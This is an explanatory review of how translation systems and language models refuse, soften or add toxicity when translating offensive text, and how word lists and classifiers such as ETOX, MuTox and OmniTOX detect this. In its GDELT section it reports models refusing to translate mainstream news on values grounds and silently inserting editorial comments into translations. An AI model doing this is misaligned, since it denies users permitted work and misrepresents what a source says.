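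Researchers will also undercount refusals if they search only for English apologies, because a model may refuse in the target language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual safety classifier, describes a Swahili refusal that passed a check for English phrases and entered the data labelled as harmless text. The replacement check measures how closely each output resembles a bank of refusals, whatever the language. Refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and genuine content scored between 0.40 and 0.61.

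Swear words may affect refusals less than the subject of a text. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined a different task, rewriting hate speech to remove the hate. Models refused more often when the text was more toxic overall and when it targeted people's nationality, religion or political ideology. Swear words had little effect. If translation follows the same pattern, models are more likely to refuse a cleanly worded post calling for the expulsion of a religious minority than a string of obscenities about a football referee.

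### Changes to news translations

The GDELT Project encountered related problems in ordinary journalism. In posts that appear to date from 2023, its author Kalev Leetaru described experiments with replacing older translation software with language models. The older systems attempted any article, even if the result was close to gibberish. According to the GDELT Project's *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"*, the language models changed the news in three ways:

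- They refused to translate mainstream articles, with the explanation that the story conflicted with the values of the company behind the model.
- They changed the tone. "Bidenomics" became "President Biden's economic policies", which could make an attack on Biden read as neutral. In more extreme cases, Kremlin statements came out praising the Ukrainian government and condemning Putin.
- They added comments. In GDELT's illustration, a Russian official says that the army will stay in Ukraine until it has removed all the Nazis, and the translation continues with a sentence calling this a false pretext for the invasion.

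The change to "Bidenomics" is a mild case of softening because it replaces a loaded term with a neutral one, even though the word is not profane. The added comment is worse than a refusal in one respect, because the models rarely separated such comments from the translation and an analyst could therefore believe that a Russian official had publicly admitted to lying.

A follow-up post, the GDELT Project's *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation*, reports far higher refusal rates for news about Islam and other non-Western religions, indigenous peoples, women's and LGBTQ+ issues, and discrimination. If so, safeguards against prejudice would block translation of news about its victims. The claim is plausible because reports on discrimination often quote the abuse they describe. But the two posts contain no counts and don't name the models. The only figure from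 these experiments is PaLM's 6 failures in 11 attempts, all on a single passage.

These reports describe an early stage of the technology. According to DigitalToday's *AI translates 25 years of news in 100 countries*, GDELT announced in February 2026 that it had used AI to translate about 3 million television news broadcasts. The job covered 62 billion characters and cost about $74,634. Refusals evidently did not stop a project of that size, although some broadcasts may have come out blank or altered.

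### How common softening is

Researchers can count refusals fairly easily once they have found them, but softening is harder to measure because someone has to compare the strength of two texts. The largest study of unrequested softening, *What's Taboo for You?*, concerns paraphrases within English, so it is only indirect evidence about translation. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected 23,347 sentences containing slurs, obscenities and other sensitive expressions. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase each one three times, with no instruction about tone.

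Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics then labelled a sample of originals and paraphrases as polite, informal, derogatory or taboo, without knowing which were paraphrases. After paraphrasing, only 15.6% of the taboo sentences were still labelled taboo, and 37.9% of the derogatory ones were still labelled derogatory. About half of the taboo sentences became informal. One original opened by addressing someone with an anti-gay slur. The model changed the slur to "individual" in two of its three paraphrases, but one of those two kept a crude sexual phrase from later in the sentence.

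GPT-4o-mini refused only 232 of the 70,041 paraphrase requests (0.33%), so a test that counted only refusals would have suggested that the model almost always handles offensive language. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that training against harmful output caused the softening, but they had no version of the model without that training to compare. Translation also allows less freedom in wording than paraphrasing, so softening could be much less common in translations.

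Small studies of translation itself reach different conclusions. *Human, ChatGPT and DeepSeek Translation of Arabic Taboo Expressions* compares translations of passages from Nawal El Saadawi's novel *Woman at Point Zero*. ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek tended to neutralise, weaken or misread the taboo expressions, which the published human translation preserved better. The study covers a single novel and gives its sample size as 20 expressions in one place and 50 in another.

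*A comparison of Disney+ subtitles and ChatGPT-generated Indonesian translations* examines how swearing in two English-language films was translated. The Disney+ subtitles most often deleted the taboo expression, while ChatGPT most often used an Indonesian taboo expression. ChatGPT's translations were often literal, and revising the prompts changed them little. The study's summary doesn't specify which version of ChatGPT was tested, but the result suggests that safety training doesn't always make translations more polite.

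Systems that are not chat assistants also soften offensive text. Alshalan, Farghal and Haider (2025), in *Netflix versus Google Translate*, examined Arabic renderings of 110 excrement-related expressions from the film *The Wolf of Wall Street*. Google Translate understated 90.91% of them. Netflix's subtitles understated 58.18%, made 27.27% of them more explicit and left out the rest. A translation system can learn milder wording from human translators who toned down their work, and formal written Arabic has few vulgar words to choose from. Both factors also affect language models, so a soft Arabic translation from ChatGPT is weak evidence of safety training.

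The best evidence that softening can be rare comes from a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, used it to translate about 50,000 English posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish for research on moral language. An audit of about 200 posts from each of ten groups found no detectable problem in 94.6% of the posts. Another 3.9% had minor problems, a category that includes softened tone, inconsistent slang and formatting faults. The remaining 1.5% had errors, which included unnecessary refusals, bad grammar, reversed meanings and untranslated passages.

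Softening and refusal together therefore affected at most 5.4% of the audited posts, and probably fewer. One of the ten groups came from a hate speech collection, and 94% of the posts in that group passed, close to the average. Claude's training to be harmless evidently did not stop it from translating such posts.

Those figures are weak evidence of what Claude does by default, because Skórski told it to preserve slang, vulgarity and aggression exactly, and supplied "kurwa", a strong Polish swear word, as the equivalent of "wtf". Many of the posts, such as tweets about Hurricane Sandy, probably contained nothing offensive to soften, so the failure rate among offensive posts alone could be higher. The judge was also a Claude Sonnet model, which might miss softening that it would produce itself, although a person validated the overall scores.

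An automated judge can also reject accurate translations. The *HaloGuard 1.0* developers used a language model to check that translations of harmful requests kept their intent. In a small Amharic trial, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review and the refusal check had found accurate.

None of these results cover the strongest models of late 2026. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most recent model named, shows that a capable model can keep most of the tone of offensive posts when the prompt asks for it. Gemma's invented swear words show that the same kind of request can go too far, and Claude's translations show a hint of this too. One Reddit user asked about "sleeping with" a woman to break up a couple, and Claude's Polish version used "przeleciałem ją", which is closer to "I banged her". The prompt may have encouraged such choices, since its example translation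 for Twitter ended with the swear word "kurwa", while the original tweet had no swear words and ended with "smh" ("shaking my head").

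## How systems add toxicity that the source does not contain

Gemma and Claude added vulgarity when prompted to preserve any in the source. Dedicated translation models also add toxicity without such a prompt, sometimes to a sentence as bland as "I love being chubby". Some of these errors come from choosing the wrong sense of a word. Others occur when a system replaces an unfamiliar name or rare word with something similar. Still others are hallucinations, in which the offensive words correspond to nothing in the source.

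### Wrong senses, near matches and hallucinations

"Queer" is a neutral description in "I am a queer parent" but an insult in some other sentences. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, a study by researchers at Meta and a Spanish university, found that NLLB-200 sometimes translated the word into Spanish and Catalan as "marica", a homophobic slur that is related in meaning but far more offensive.

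Whether a word leads to a toxic translation depends partly on the rest of the sentence. The researchers tried each descriptive word in an average of about 780 English sentences. "Queer" led to 374 toxic translations in Kinyarwanda (about half the sentences), 218 in French, 201 in Basque and 24 in Catalan.

Other toxic translations have no basis in any sense of the source word. "Hi! I'm a gangly child" became "Hola, sóc un nen malparit" in Catalan, which calls the child a bastard. "Gangly" is uncommon, so the model may have had few examples to learn from. The researchers also tested rare and made-up words such as "blicket" and "doff". The larger of two NLLB models often gave toxic translations of "doff", perhaps because it resembles "dof", South African slang for stupid. The smaller model did not, and the researchers suggest that the larger one was better at guessing the slang behind a misspelling.

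Spelling mistakes can also cause systems to add toxicity. Al Sharou (2025), in *When Machine-generated Mistranslation on Social Media Becomes Misinformation*, cites an English complaint about pollution in which the writer typed "your" for "you're": "your killing the f***ing planet". Google Translate turned it into Arabic as "may the damn planet kill you".

In one example of hallucination, NLLB-200 translated the sentence about being chubby into French as "J'adore être une grosse chatte". "Grosse" (fat) is a blunt but recognisable translation of "chubby". "Chatte" can mean a female cat, but it is also a vulgar word for the female genitals, and nothing in the English corresponds to either meaning. French usually needs a noun after "une grosse", and the model seems to have relied on the words it had already generated and added a noun that often follows them.

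### Xi Jinping's name in Burmese

On the second day of Chinese president Xi Jinping's state visit to Myanmar in January 2020, users found that Facebook was translating his name from Burmese into English as "Mr Shithole". The error appeared throughout the translation of a statement on the official page of Aung San Suu Kyi, the country's civilian leader. A headline from the Irrawaddy, a local news outlet, was translated as "Dinner honours president shithole".

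Facebook blamed a technical error after its system translated Xi Jinping's name from Burmese as "shithole". According to the Reuters report in DispatchLIVE, *Facebook says technical error caused vulgar translation*, the company said its system did not have the name in its Burmese data and had guessed. In tests, similar Burmese words beginning with "xi" and "shi" also came out as "shithole". Google's translation software did not make the same mistake.

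The guess probably had something to do with a Burmese phrase that sounds like the name. Language Log's *President Shithole* quotes a New York Times article in which a man named Wong gives the phrase as "chi kyin phyin", roughly "feces hole buttocks". The same post includes a comparison by Julian Wheatley, who read the Burmese text:

| | Pronunciation | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping's name in Burmese | /ʃḭ tɕḭ̃ phjĩ/ | None, as it is a foreign name |
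| The vulgar phrase | /tɕʰi tɕĩ phĩ/ | shit, excrement, anus |

The two differ in the opening consonant, the tone of the first two syllables and a "y" sound in the last. With "Mister" in front, the phrase becomes "Mr Shithole". Wheatley still thought the explanation was a bit far-fetched.

There is some reason for that doubt, because Facebook's system was translating written text, and a similarity in sound could matter only if the spellings were also similar. Translation models commonly split an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces that appear elsewhere in their training data, and pieces of Xi's name may have matched pieces of the phrase. But the other words that were translated as "shithole" apparently shared only their opening with the name, which suggests that a match across all three syllables wasn't necessary. Facebook explained why the system had to guess, but not why it produced an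 obscenity.

Global Voices reports that Facebook took more than 24 hours to correct the translation that insulted a visiting president, and that it switched off Burmese-to-English translation for a time. Facebook had done the same less than two years earlier, in 2018, after Reuters found that it had translated a post advocating the killing of Muslims as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar".

### "Terrorist" in Palestinian profiles

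In October 2023, soon after Hamas attacked Israel, an Instagram user wrote a bio to test a translation fault that a Palestinian friend had noticed. The bio contained the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag emoji and the Arabic phrase "alhamdulillah" ("praise be to God"). Instagram's "see translation" button rendered it as "Praise be to God, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom", according to the BBC's *Instagram sorry for adding 'terrorist' to some Palestinian user bios*. The user said the fault had lasted at least three hours.

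404 Media reported two further results from the same user. The system accurately translated the Arabic phrase alone as "Thank God". After he posted about the fault, it translated the full profile as "Palestinian terrorists", the flag and "Praise be to Allah". The invented clause about fighting was gone, but the slur remained.

Meta, which owns Instagram, apologised and said it had fixed a problem "that briefly caused inappropriate Arabic translations". Six days later it still had not said what the problem was, according to 404 Media's *Instagram Is Hiding Its 'Palestinian Terrorists' Translation Problem Inside a Black Box*.

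Internal documents seen by reporters for The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023) give a fuller account, and The Verge's *Meta's moderators can't agree on how to deal with harmful content* (2023) quotes the relevant passage. Meta had declared a "site event", its term for a problem that needs fixing immediately, because its systems were mistranslating several harmless Arabic references to Palestinians. An investigation attributed the errors to hallucinations by a machine learning system.

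That diagnosis fits the output, since nothing in the profile mentioned terrorists or fighting. But "hallucination" names the kind of error and doesn't explain why the system produced that particular word. The translation also depended partly on the source, because the error disappeared when the user removed "Palestinian" and the flag.

Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia, researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, suggested to 404 Media that the system had learned the association from its training data. The web contains years of writing that links Palestinians with terrorism, and a model could reproduce that link when the source text provided little context. Al Sharou describes a related case from 2022, when Google Translate illustrated an Arabic word for planning with the phrase "planning to blow up the car". Google blamed biased data and removed the example.

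The hypothesis is plausible but unconfirmed. Nicholas and Bhatia said they could not be certain what had happened, and Nicholas did not know whether any bias lay in the English data, the Arabic data or somewhere else. Meta would not tell 404 Media which translation model Instagram was using.

### Measuring added toxicity in 164 languages

Cases like these reach the news because they are shocking, so they don't show how often systems add toxicity. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) was the first large study to measure this. It used a version of NLLB-200 to translate 472,991 English sentences into each of 164 languages.

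The sentences came from HolisticBias, a dataset that combines templates with nouns and nearly 600 descriptors. For example, the template "I am a [noun phrase]", the noun "parent" and the descriptor "disabled" give "I am a disabled parent". The descriptors cover 13 categories, including religion, race, ability, body type and sexual orientation. Ordinary test sets contain too few sentences like these. Translations of a standard set of formal sentences contained only five confirmed toxic items across the eight output languages that people later checked.

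A sentence counted as toxic if it contained any term from the word list for its language. None of the English sentences did, so the researchers treated every match in a translation as added toxicity. But some of the English sentences were hostile without containing a listed word, such as those built from the templates "I hate [group]" and "I think [group] are the worst". These templates were the most likely to produce toxic translations.

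Added toxicity ranged from 0% to 5% of sentences, depending on the language, and averaged 0.36%, or about 1,700 sentences per language. The range stops at 5% because the researchers removed languages above that level, judging the word lists for those languages to be faulty. All but 13 languages were below 1%. Six were above 2%: Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin.

The researchers conclude that the worst-affected languages tend to be low-resource ones, with at most a million sentence pairs available for training. All of the six except Indonesian and Tswana fit that description. But across all the languages, added toxicity had almost no correlation with translation quality (−0.06). In Yoruba and Luo, most of the toxic words corresponded to part of the template, almost always the word "worst", and in Southwestern Dinka over half corresponded to the noun. A single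 bad translation, or one ordinary word on a toxicity list, could therefore account for much of a language's score.

Among the categories, nonsense words had the highest rate of added toxicity, at 3.0%, which fits the idea that unknown words lead to mistranslations. Sexual orientation followed at 1.5%, then gender and sex (0.7%) and ability (0.4%). "Gay", "lesbian" and "queer" very often had toxic translations. Other problem words included "disabled", "poor", "foreign-born", "Black" and "barrel-chested".

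Native-speaking linguists then checked every flagged sentence in eight languages, counting the two forms of written Chinese separately:

| Output language | Flagged | Confirmed toxic | Confirmed per 10,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 4,951 | 105 |
| Basque | 4,802 | 4,757 | 101 |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 1,827 | 39 |
| French | 898 | 897 | 19 |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 765 | 16 |
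| Catalan | 158 | 158 | 3 |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 49 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Chinese (Traditional) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The linguists confirmed 94% of the flagged sentences overall, so the problem is not just a product of crude word lists. The lists were much less reliable for Persian and Simplified Chinese. The linguists did not check any of the six languages with the highest rates, so those scores are less certain than the ones for Basque and Kinyarwanda.

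The linguists also read up to 300 unflagged sentences per language and found that the lists had missed toxicity in at most 2.9% of them. This figure understates the misses in those samples, because the linguists counted only variants of words already on the lists, such as a plural that a list had left out. But the researchers drew the samples from the kinds of sentence most likely to cause trouble, so the figure can't be applied to the whole dataset.

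These rates come from one 2022 model tested on an unusually difficult set of sentences, so they don't measure how often today's systems add toxicity in everyday use.

### How much of a word comes from the source

To investigate the causes, the researchers measured *source contribution*, the share of the influence on each output word that comes from the source text rather than from earlier output words. They used a method called ALTI+, which traces the influence of each source word and each earlier output word through the model's layers. It assigns each of these words a share, and the shares add up to 1. The source contribution is the sum of the source words' shares.

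Costa-jussà and colleagues had already measured source contribution in a few NLLB-200 translations. It was only 0.20 when the model added "ass" to a translation from Quechua, and 0.35 for "idiots" in a translation from Wolof. Both look like hallucinations. It was 0.68 when the model rendered an animal's claw as "penis", which suggests that the model was using the source but mistranslating it. An accurate translation containing "Nazis" scored 0.77.

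The causes are harder to separate in the larger study. Its researchers treated a word with a source contribution below 0.40 as much more likely to be a hallucination. Among output words that corresponded to a descriptor, 54.4% of the toxic ones fell below that threshold, but so did 45.2% of the harmless ones. The average contributions were almost identical, at 0.401 for toxic words and 0.407 for harmless ones. A low contribution is therefore weak evidence that a given word is a hallucination.

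The study's best-known result is that source contribution "significantly" correlates with toxicity in 84% of languages. To get this figure, the researchers compared the median source contribution of the toxic translations of descriptors with that of the harmless ones in each language with any added toxicity. The difference was statistically significant in 84% of these languages.

This shows that the two groups of translations usually differ, but not by how much. With so many sentences, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, and sentences built from the same templates are not independent evidence. The test also does not account for which median is higher. A more specific test, of whether toxic translations were more likely to fall below 0.40, gave a significant result in 59% of languages. Across languages, average source contribution did not correlate significantly with the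 rate of toxicity.

A rare word in the source could both make the model rely less on the source and make a toxic mistranslation more likely, so the 84% does not show that hallucination causes any of the added toxicity, let alone 84% of it. In their appendix, the researchers conclude only that source contribution "may play some small role".

Source contribution was more informative in combination with a measure of instability. The researchers looked at how a descriptor's translation changed when they swapped the noun, for example from "gangly child" to "gangly parent". They measured the variation with Gini impurity:

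Gini impurity = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

The impurity is 1 minus the sum of p², where each p is the share of the sentences in which the model used a particular translation. If "gangly" always has the same translation, the impurity is 0. If the model uses ten different translations equally often, it is 1 − 10 × (0.1)², or 0.9. Translations with an impurity above 0.9 and a source contribution below 0.40 were toxic 0.60% of the time, twice the overall rate of 0.30% for descriptors. But this group contained only 22.3% of the toxic translations.

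The total source contribution may also be too crude a measure, because a model could have an adequate total while relying on the wrong part of the sentence. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) examined hallucinations produced by altering the source sentences in translation between English and Chinese. When the model hallucinated, it drew disproportionately on the beginning of the source, and this pattern changed little from one output word to the next.

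The evidence is stronger for another cause, the training data, because it comes from an experiment rather than a comparison of medians. In a smaller experiment, the 164-language study trained new models after removing sentence pairs with more toxic terms on one side than on the other. This eliminated most of the toxicity that the word lists had detected.

### Why the harm is uneven

In the 164-language study, sentences with descriptors of sexual orientation led to toxic translations about four times as often as the average sentence. A gay parent who uses the system to introduce himself therefore runs a higher risk than most people of appearing to use a slur. He can't easily reword the sentence to avoid this, because the word that causes the problem is the one that describes him. The risk also varies by target language. The study's linguists confirmed about 31 times as many toxic translations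 in Kinyarwanda as in Catalan.

Nonsense words had an even higher rate of added toxicity, but a bad translation of "blicket" insults no existing group. Translating "gay" as a slur repeats an insult that many gay people have already heard, and it can make the writer look like a bigot or the reader feel attacked.

Some errors are also easier to believe than others. Anyone who saw "Dinner honours president shithole" in a news headline would suspect the software. But "Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom" is fluent, matches an existing prejudice, and appeared during a war, so a reader who knew no Arabic might well have taken it as the user's own statement.

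In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker in the West Bank over a mistranslated Facebook post, according to Al Sharou. He had written "good morning" in Arabic, which Facebook translated as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, and the police held him for several hours. The same mistranslation of a tourist's post would probably have caused only confusion.

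Al Sharou argues that Meta also responds unevenly. The company explained the error with Xi's name in detail and turned off the translation feature. When Facebook mistranslated a Thai broadcaster's headline about the king's birthday as a reference to his "Memorial Day", it apologised formally and turned the feature off again. The Palestinian users received an apology and much less information. Four well-publicised cases can't establish a general policy, and a missing name is easier to explain than a hallucination. Internally, Meta treated the Instagram error as urgent. But its investigators reached a conclusion about the cause, and the public learned of it from leaked documents.

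## Detecting added toxicity with word lists and classifiers

The 164-language study measured added toxicity by searching the translations for listed words. A word list is easy to inspect, but it misses any insult that uses no listed word. Newer detectors score each sentence with a toxicity classifier, a model that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic. Classifiers catch more, but the same remark can score much higher in one language than in another, which makes it hard to compare a source with its translation.

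### How the word lists work

Costa-jussà and colleagues chose word lists for NLLB-200 because a classifier needs many labelled examples, which most of the 200 languages lacked. Lists also let anyone check which word caused a match.

The team wrote a list of English terms and had it professionally translated. For each term, a template gave the type (a slur, for example, or a sexual term), part of speech, register and a pointer to the dictionary definition of the toxic sense. Translators could enter other forms of a word, such as plurals, and replace an ambiguous word with a short phrase that was more clearly toxic. They could also add about 40 local terms with no direct English equivalent.

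The finished lists range from 36 to 6,078 entries, with a median of 143. Grammar explains some of the variation. Czech and Polish words take many endings, and their lists have 2,534 and 2,004 entries.

ETOX, the tool that applies the lists, looks for whole words and phrases. It finds "ass" in "what an ass" but not in "bass" or "assistant". To look for added toxicity, a researcher checks the source against one language's list and the output against the other's, then compares the matches. Suppose that the French and English lists both contain "idiot" and that the English list also contains "fuck":

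| Translation of "Ferme-la, espèce d'idiot" | Matches in source | Matches in output | Surplus in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shut up, you idiot." | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Shut the fuck up, you idiot." | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| "Be quiet, silly." | 1 | 0 | None |

The comparison works only if the two lists contain equivalent terms. If the French list lacked "idiot", the faithful translation would contain one more listed term than the source and look like added toxicity. Gaps like this are likely, because nearly all the lists began as translations of mostly American English terms. Some translators tried to supply an equivalent for every entry, even when their language had none, and insults that don't exist in English were harder to collect.

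### What the lists miss and what they wrongly flag

Two measures describe a detector's errors. *Precision* is the share of flagged sentences that really are toxic, and *recall* is the share of toxic sentences that the detector flags. The NLLB team measured both on English internet comments, 13.8% of which carried a toxic label, and then on NLLB-200's translations of the same comments:

| Text and rule | Precision | Recall |
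|---|---|---|
| English, at least one listed item | 62.8% | 71.4% |
| English, at least two listed items | 88.1% | 19.7% |
| French translation, at least one listed item | 59.6% | 63.6% |
| Average of the better-translated languages, at least one listed item | 56.0% | 22.8% |

Requiring two listed items makes flags more reliable, but it misses four-fifths of the toxic comments. The average recall in the last row may be low because the lists lack the right words, or because NLLB-200 dropped or softened the insults and left nothing for the lists to match. The team had no labelled comments in most of the languages, so it could not tell these causes apart.

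*MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by having native speakers label recordings in 30 languages, with 20,000 clips each in English and Spanish and 4,000 in each of the others. On automatic transcripts of the clips, ETOX had an average precision of 0.17 and an average recall of 0.35, so about five in six of its flags were wrong and it missed about two-thirds of the toxic clips. Transcription errors caused some of these mistakes. The researchers had also used ETOX and another classifier to select many of the clips, so the figures don't show how well ETOX works on ordinary speech.

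Many false alarms come from words with innocent uses. "Tits" are also birds, and because the software converts everything to lower case, the name "Dick" looks the same as the insult. In the English recordings, "stupid" and "fool" caused many false alarms, as did "tonto" (silly) and "maldito" (damned) in Spanish. The labelling rules may explain part of this, since they excluded hostility toward things, as in "I hate this movie!". Forms of "fuck" and "shit" were much more reliable, with a precision above 0.8.

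Finding whole words is difficult in some scripts. The NLLB team used software to split text in Chinese, Burmese and several other languages into pieces before searching it. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, the 164-language study, left out 27 languages, including Burmese, Hindi and Thai, because even this splitting did not separate the words well enough. In the *MuTox* test, ETOX found none of the toxic clips in Mandarin or Urdu.

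A list must also include every form and spelling of a word, including plurals. *SeamlessM4T* (2023), a paper on a model that translates speech and text, reports that the Catalan swear word "merda" usually appeared as "mereda" in the written form of the spoken output, so the list missed it. The measured rate of added toxicity on the HolisticBias sentences was 0.13% for spoken output and 0.19% for written output. Some of that difference may therefore come from spelling.

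People also disguise insults. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes keyword lists as brittle when writers paraphrase, obscure their spelling or use dialect. The NLLB team let translators add disguised spellings such as "sh1t" to the word lists but did not ask for them.

Better handling of spelling would not help a word list detect the threat "it would be a shame if something happened to your family", because every word in it is harmless. *MuTox* includes this example in its labelling instructions. ETOX found more than 80% of the profanity in the *MuTox* recordings but did poorly on hate speech and violent or bullying language.

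Counting words also misses translations that change only the strength of an insult. If "idiot" becomes something much nastier and both words are on the lists, the count stays the same. For *Seamless*, Meta employees tried to provoke serious errors in a speech translation model. About 27% of the toxicity errors they found were changes in intensity, with toxic language in both the source and the translation.

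### Classifiers built on sentence embeddings

The MuTox classifier judges the whole sentence. It has two parts:

- An encoder called SONAR turns a sentence, written or spoken, into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Sentences with the same meaning should get similar embeddings in any language.
- A small neural network with about 600,000 adjustable values turns the embedding into a toxicity score.

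"Shut up, you idiot" and "Ferme-la, espèce d'idiot" should have similar embeddings, so a network trained to flag the English sentence should also flag the French one, in principle without any French training examples.

With its precision set to about 0.3 in most languages, MuTox found an average of 58% of the toxic clips from their transcripts, while ETOX found 35% at a much lower precision. A version of MuTox trained only on English and Spanish did nearly as well on the other 28 languages as the version trained on all 30.

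AUC, short for "area under the curve", is a standard measure for comparing classifiers. It is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and always scoring the toxic sentence higher gives an AUC of 1. The measure doesn't depend on the threshold for calling a sentence toxic.

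In March 2026, *Omnilingual MT* introduced OmniTOX, a successor to MuTox with a new encoder that supports more than 1,600 languages, up from 200. Its per-language AUC averaged 0.86, compared with 0.80 for MuTox, and it did better in 28 of 30 languages. Nearly all of the improvement came from the encoder, whose embeddings raised the average to 0.854 even with MuTox's original network design.

The researchers tested OmniTOX only in those 30 languages, because they had no labelled data for the rest. A version trained only on English and Spanish averaged 0.82 across the 30, which is encouraging. But most of the 30 are widely used languages, such as German, Russian and Mandarin, for which the encoder probably had plenty of training text. The result is therefore little evidence of how well OmniTOX would work in a language with few written records.

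Even within the 30, the AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.97. Apart from English and Spanish, each language had at most 245 test sentences, most of them non-toxic, so the individual figures are imprecise. The researchers also point out that the encoder was not trained specifically to preserve distinctions related to toxicity. If it gave "Shut up, you idiot" and "Be quiet, silly" almost the same embedding, the network could not tell them apart. People labelled the training sentences only as toxic or not, so the score does not measure how severe an insult is.

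### Why scores need correcting by language

A classifier can rank sentences well within each language and still be a poor tool for comparing a source with its translation. Suppose it scored every German sentence one point too high. The German sentences would stay in the same order, so the German AUC would not change. But faithful translations from English into German would all appear to add toxicity, and those from German into English would appear to remove it.

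Perspective API, a widely used classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, had a fault of this kind. It gives a comment a score from 0 to 1, the estimated probability that people would perceive the comment as toxic. In late 2023, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues ran it on about 1.2 million German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and on English translations they made with Argos Translate (*Toxic Bias*, 2024). The median score was 0.132 for the German tweets and 0.012 for the translations.

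This result alone does not show a bias against German, because the translation program might have dropped swear words and slang. The researchers checked this in two ways:

- They compared 10,000 German and 10,000 Italian tweets with their English translations. The German tweets typically scored 0.085 higher than the translations, while the Italian tweets scored about the same. Translation into English therefore did not lower scores in general.
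- They translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English, and again the German versions scored higher.

The second check is stronger because the first can't rule out that the program handled German worse than Italian and removed toxicity only from the German tweets. The second check starts from Italian, so the German text is itself a translation. The German scores could then be accurate only if the program added toxicity when translating into German or removed it when translating into English. However, the researchers describe this result in one sentence and give no figures.

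Other evidence points to a fault in the German scores. On a separate sample of tweets from Austria, Germany and Switzerland, a handful of scores, identical to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of the results. Scores from other countries were spread smoothly. German summaries of about 12,000 Wikipedia pages also scored higher than their English counterparts, although encyclopedias contain few insults in either language. Nobody rated the tweets by hand, so the study can't show what the correct German scores would have been.

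The bias was large enough to change moderation decisions. A moderator who removed every tweet scoring above 0.7 would remove roughly ten times as many of the German versions as of the English translations. Nogara and colleagues could not find the cause because Google does not let outsiders examine the model. They ruled out umlauts and found no particular words that explained the scores.

Researchers will soon be unable to repeat these tests. The Perspective API will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for measuring toxicity and evaluating language models.

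### How OmniTOX flags added toxicity

The *Omnilingual MT* researchers correct for this kind of bias before they compare a source with its translation. Their procedure has four steps:

1. OmniTOX gives the source and the output a raw score each, written z, which can be any positive or negative number. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a raw score into a probability, so a raw score of 0 means a probability of 0.5.
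2. The researchers subtract the language's mean raw score, μ, from each score. They calculate the means from BOUQuET, a collection of non-toxic sentences that professionals wrote and translated.
3. They subtract the corrected source score from the corrected output score: Δ = (z_output − μ_output) − (z_source − μ_source).
4. They flag the translation if Δ is above a threshold and the output's probability of being toxic is above 0.20.

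In an invented example, the mean score is −3.0 for the source language and −2.0 for the output language. The source text scores −2.8, close to average for its language, and the translation scores 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.62. Subtracting each language's mean gives corrected scores of 0.2 and 2.5, so Δ is 2.3. With a threshold of 1.5, the translation meets both conditions and is flagged.

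The first row below is that example, and the others use the same means and threshold:

| Invented case | Source score | Output score | Δ | Output probability | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless source, insulting output | −2.8 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Harmless source, faithful output | −3.0 | −1.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | No |
| Very bland source, bland output | −6.0 | −3.0 | 2.0 | 0.05 | No |
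| Insulting source, faithful output | 1.0 | 1.9 | −0.1 | 0.87 | No |

The correction matters in the second row, where the raw scores differ by 1.7, enough for a flag, but 1.0 of that is the usual difference between the two languages. In the third row, Δ is high only because the source scored unusually low, and the probability rule prevents a false alarm. The fourth row shows that the method does not penalise a system for translating an insult faithfully. A strongly negative Δ would suggest deleted toxicity, though the researchers did not use it for that.

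Subtracting a mean assumes that a language's bias is about the same for every sentence. The gap between Perspective's German and English scores was widest for the tweets with the highest German scores, but a constant shift in raw scores could have produced at least part of this pattern, though nobody has tested this. Perspective's scores are probabilities, and the same shift in raw scores changes some probabilities much more than others. The median scores of 0.012 and 0.132 are about 2.5 apart as raw scores. Adding 2.5 to the raw score of a comment with a probability of 0.5 would raise its probability to 0.92, a gap of 0.42 compared with 0.12 between the medians.

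### Setting the threshold

The researchers set a separate threshold for each translation direction in BOUQuET, such as Swahili to English. They calculated Δ for the direction's sentence pairs and put the threshold at the 95th percentile, so that about 5% of these harmless pairs would exceed it.

A false alarm rate of 5% would be far too high without the probability rule, which is meant to remove most of the false alarms. Suppose 10 in 10,000 translations contain added toxicity and the detector catches 8 of them. Without the rule, it would also flag about 500 harmless translations, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

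That rule uses the raw output score without the correction for language. A probability of 0.20 corresponds to a raw score of about −1.4, so a sentence needs to score 0.6 above average to pass in a language with a mean of −2.0, but 1.6 above average in a language with a mean of −3.0. The fourth step can therefore reintroduce some of the bias that the second step removes.

The correction also requires BOUQuET sentences in both languages. When either language has none, the researchers use raw scores for both. BOUQuET covered 207 languages at the time of the experiment, so OmniTOX scores for well over a thousand languages had no correction.

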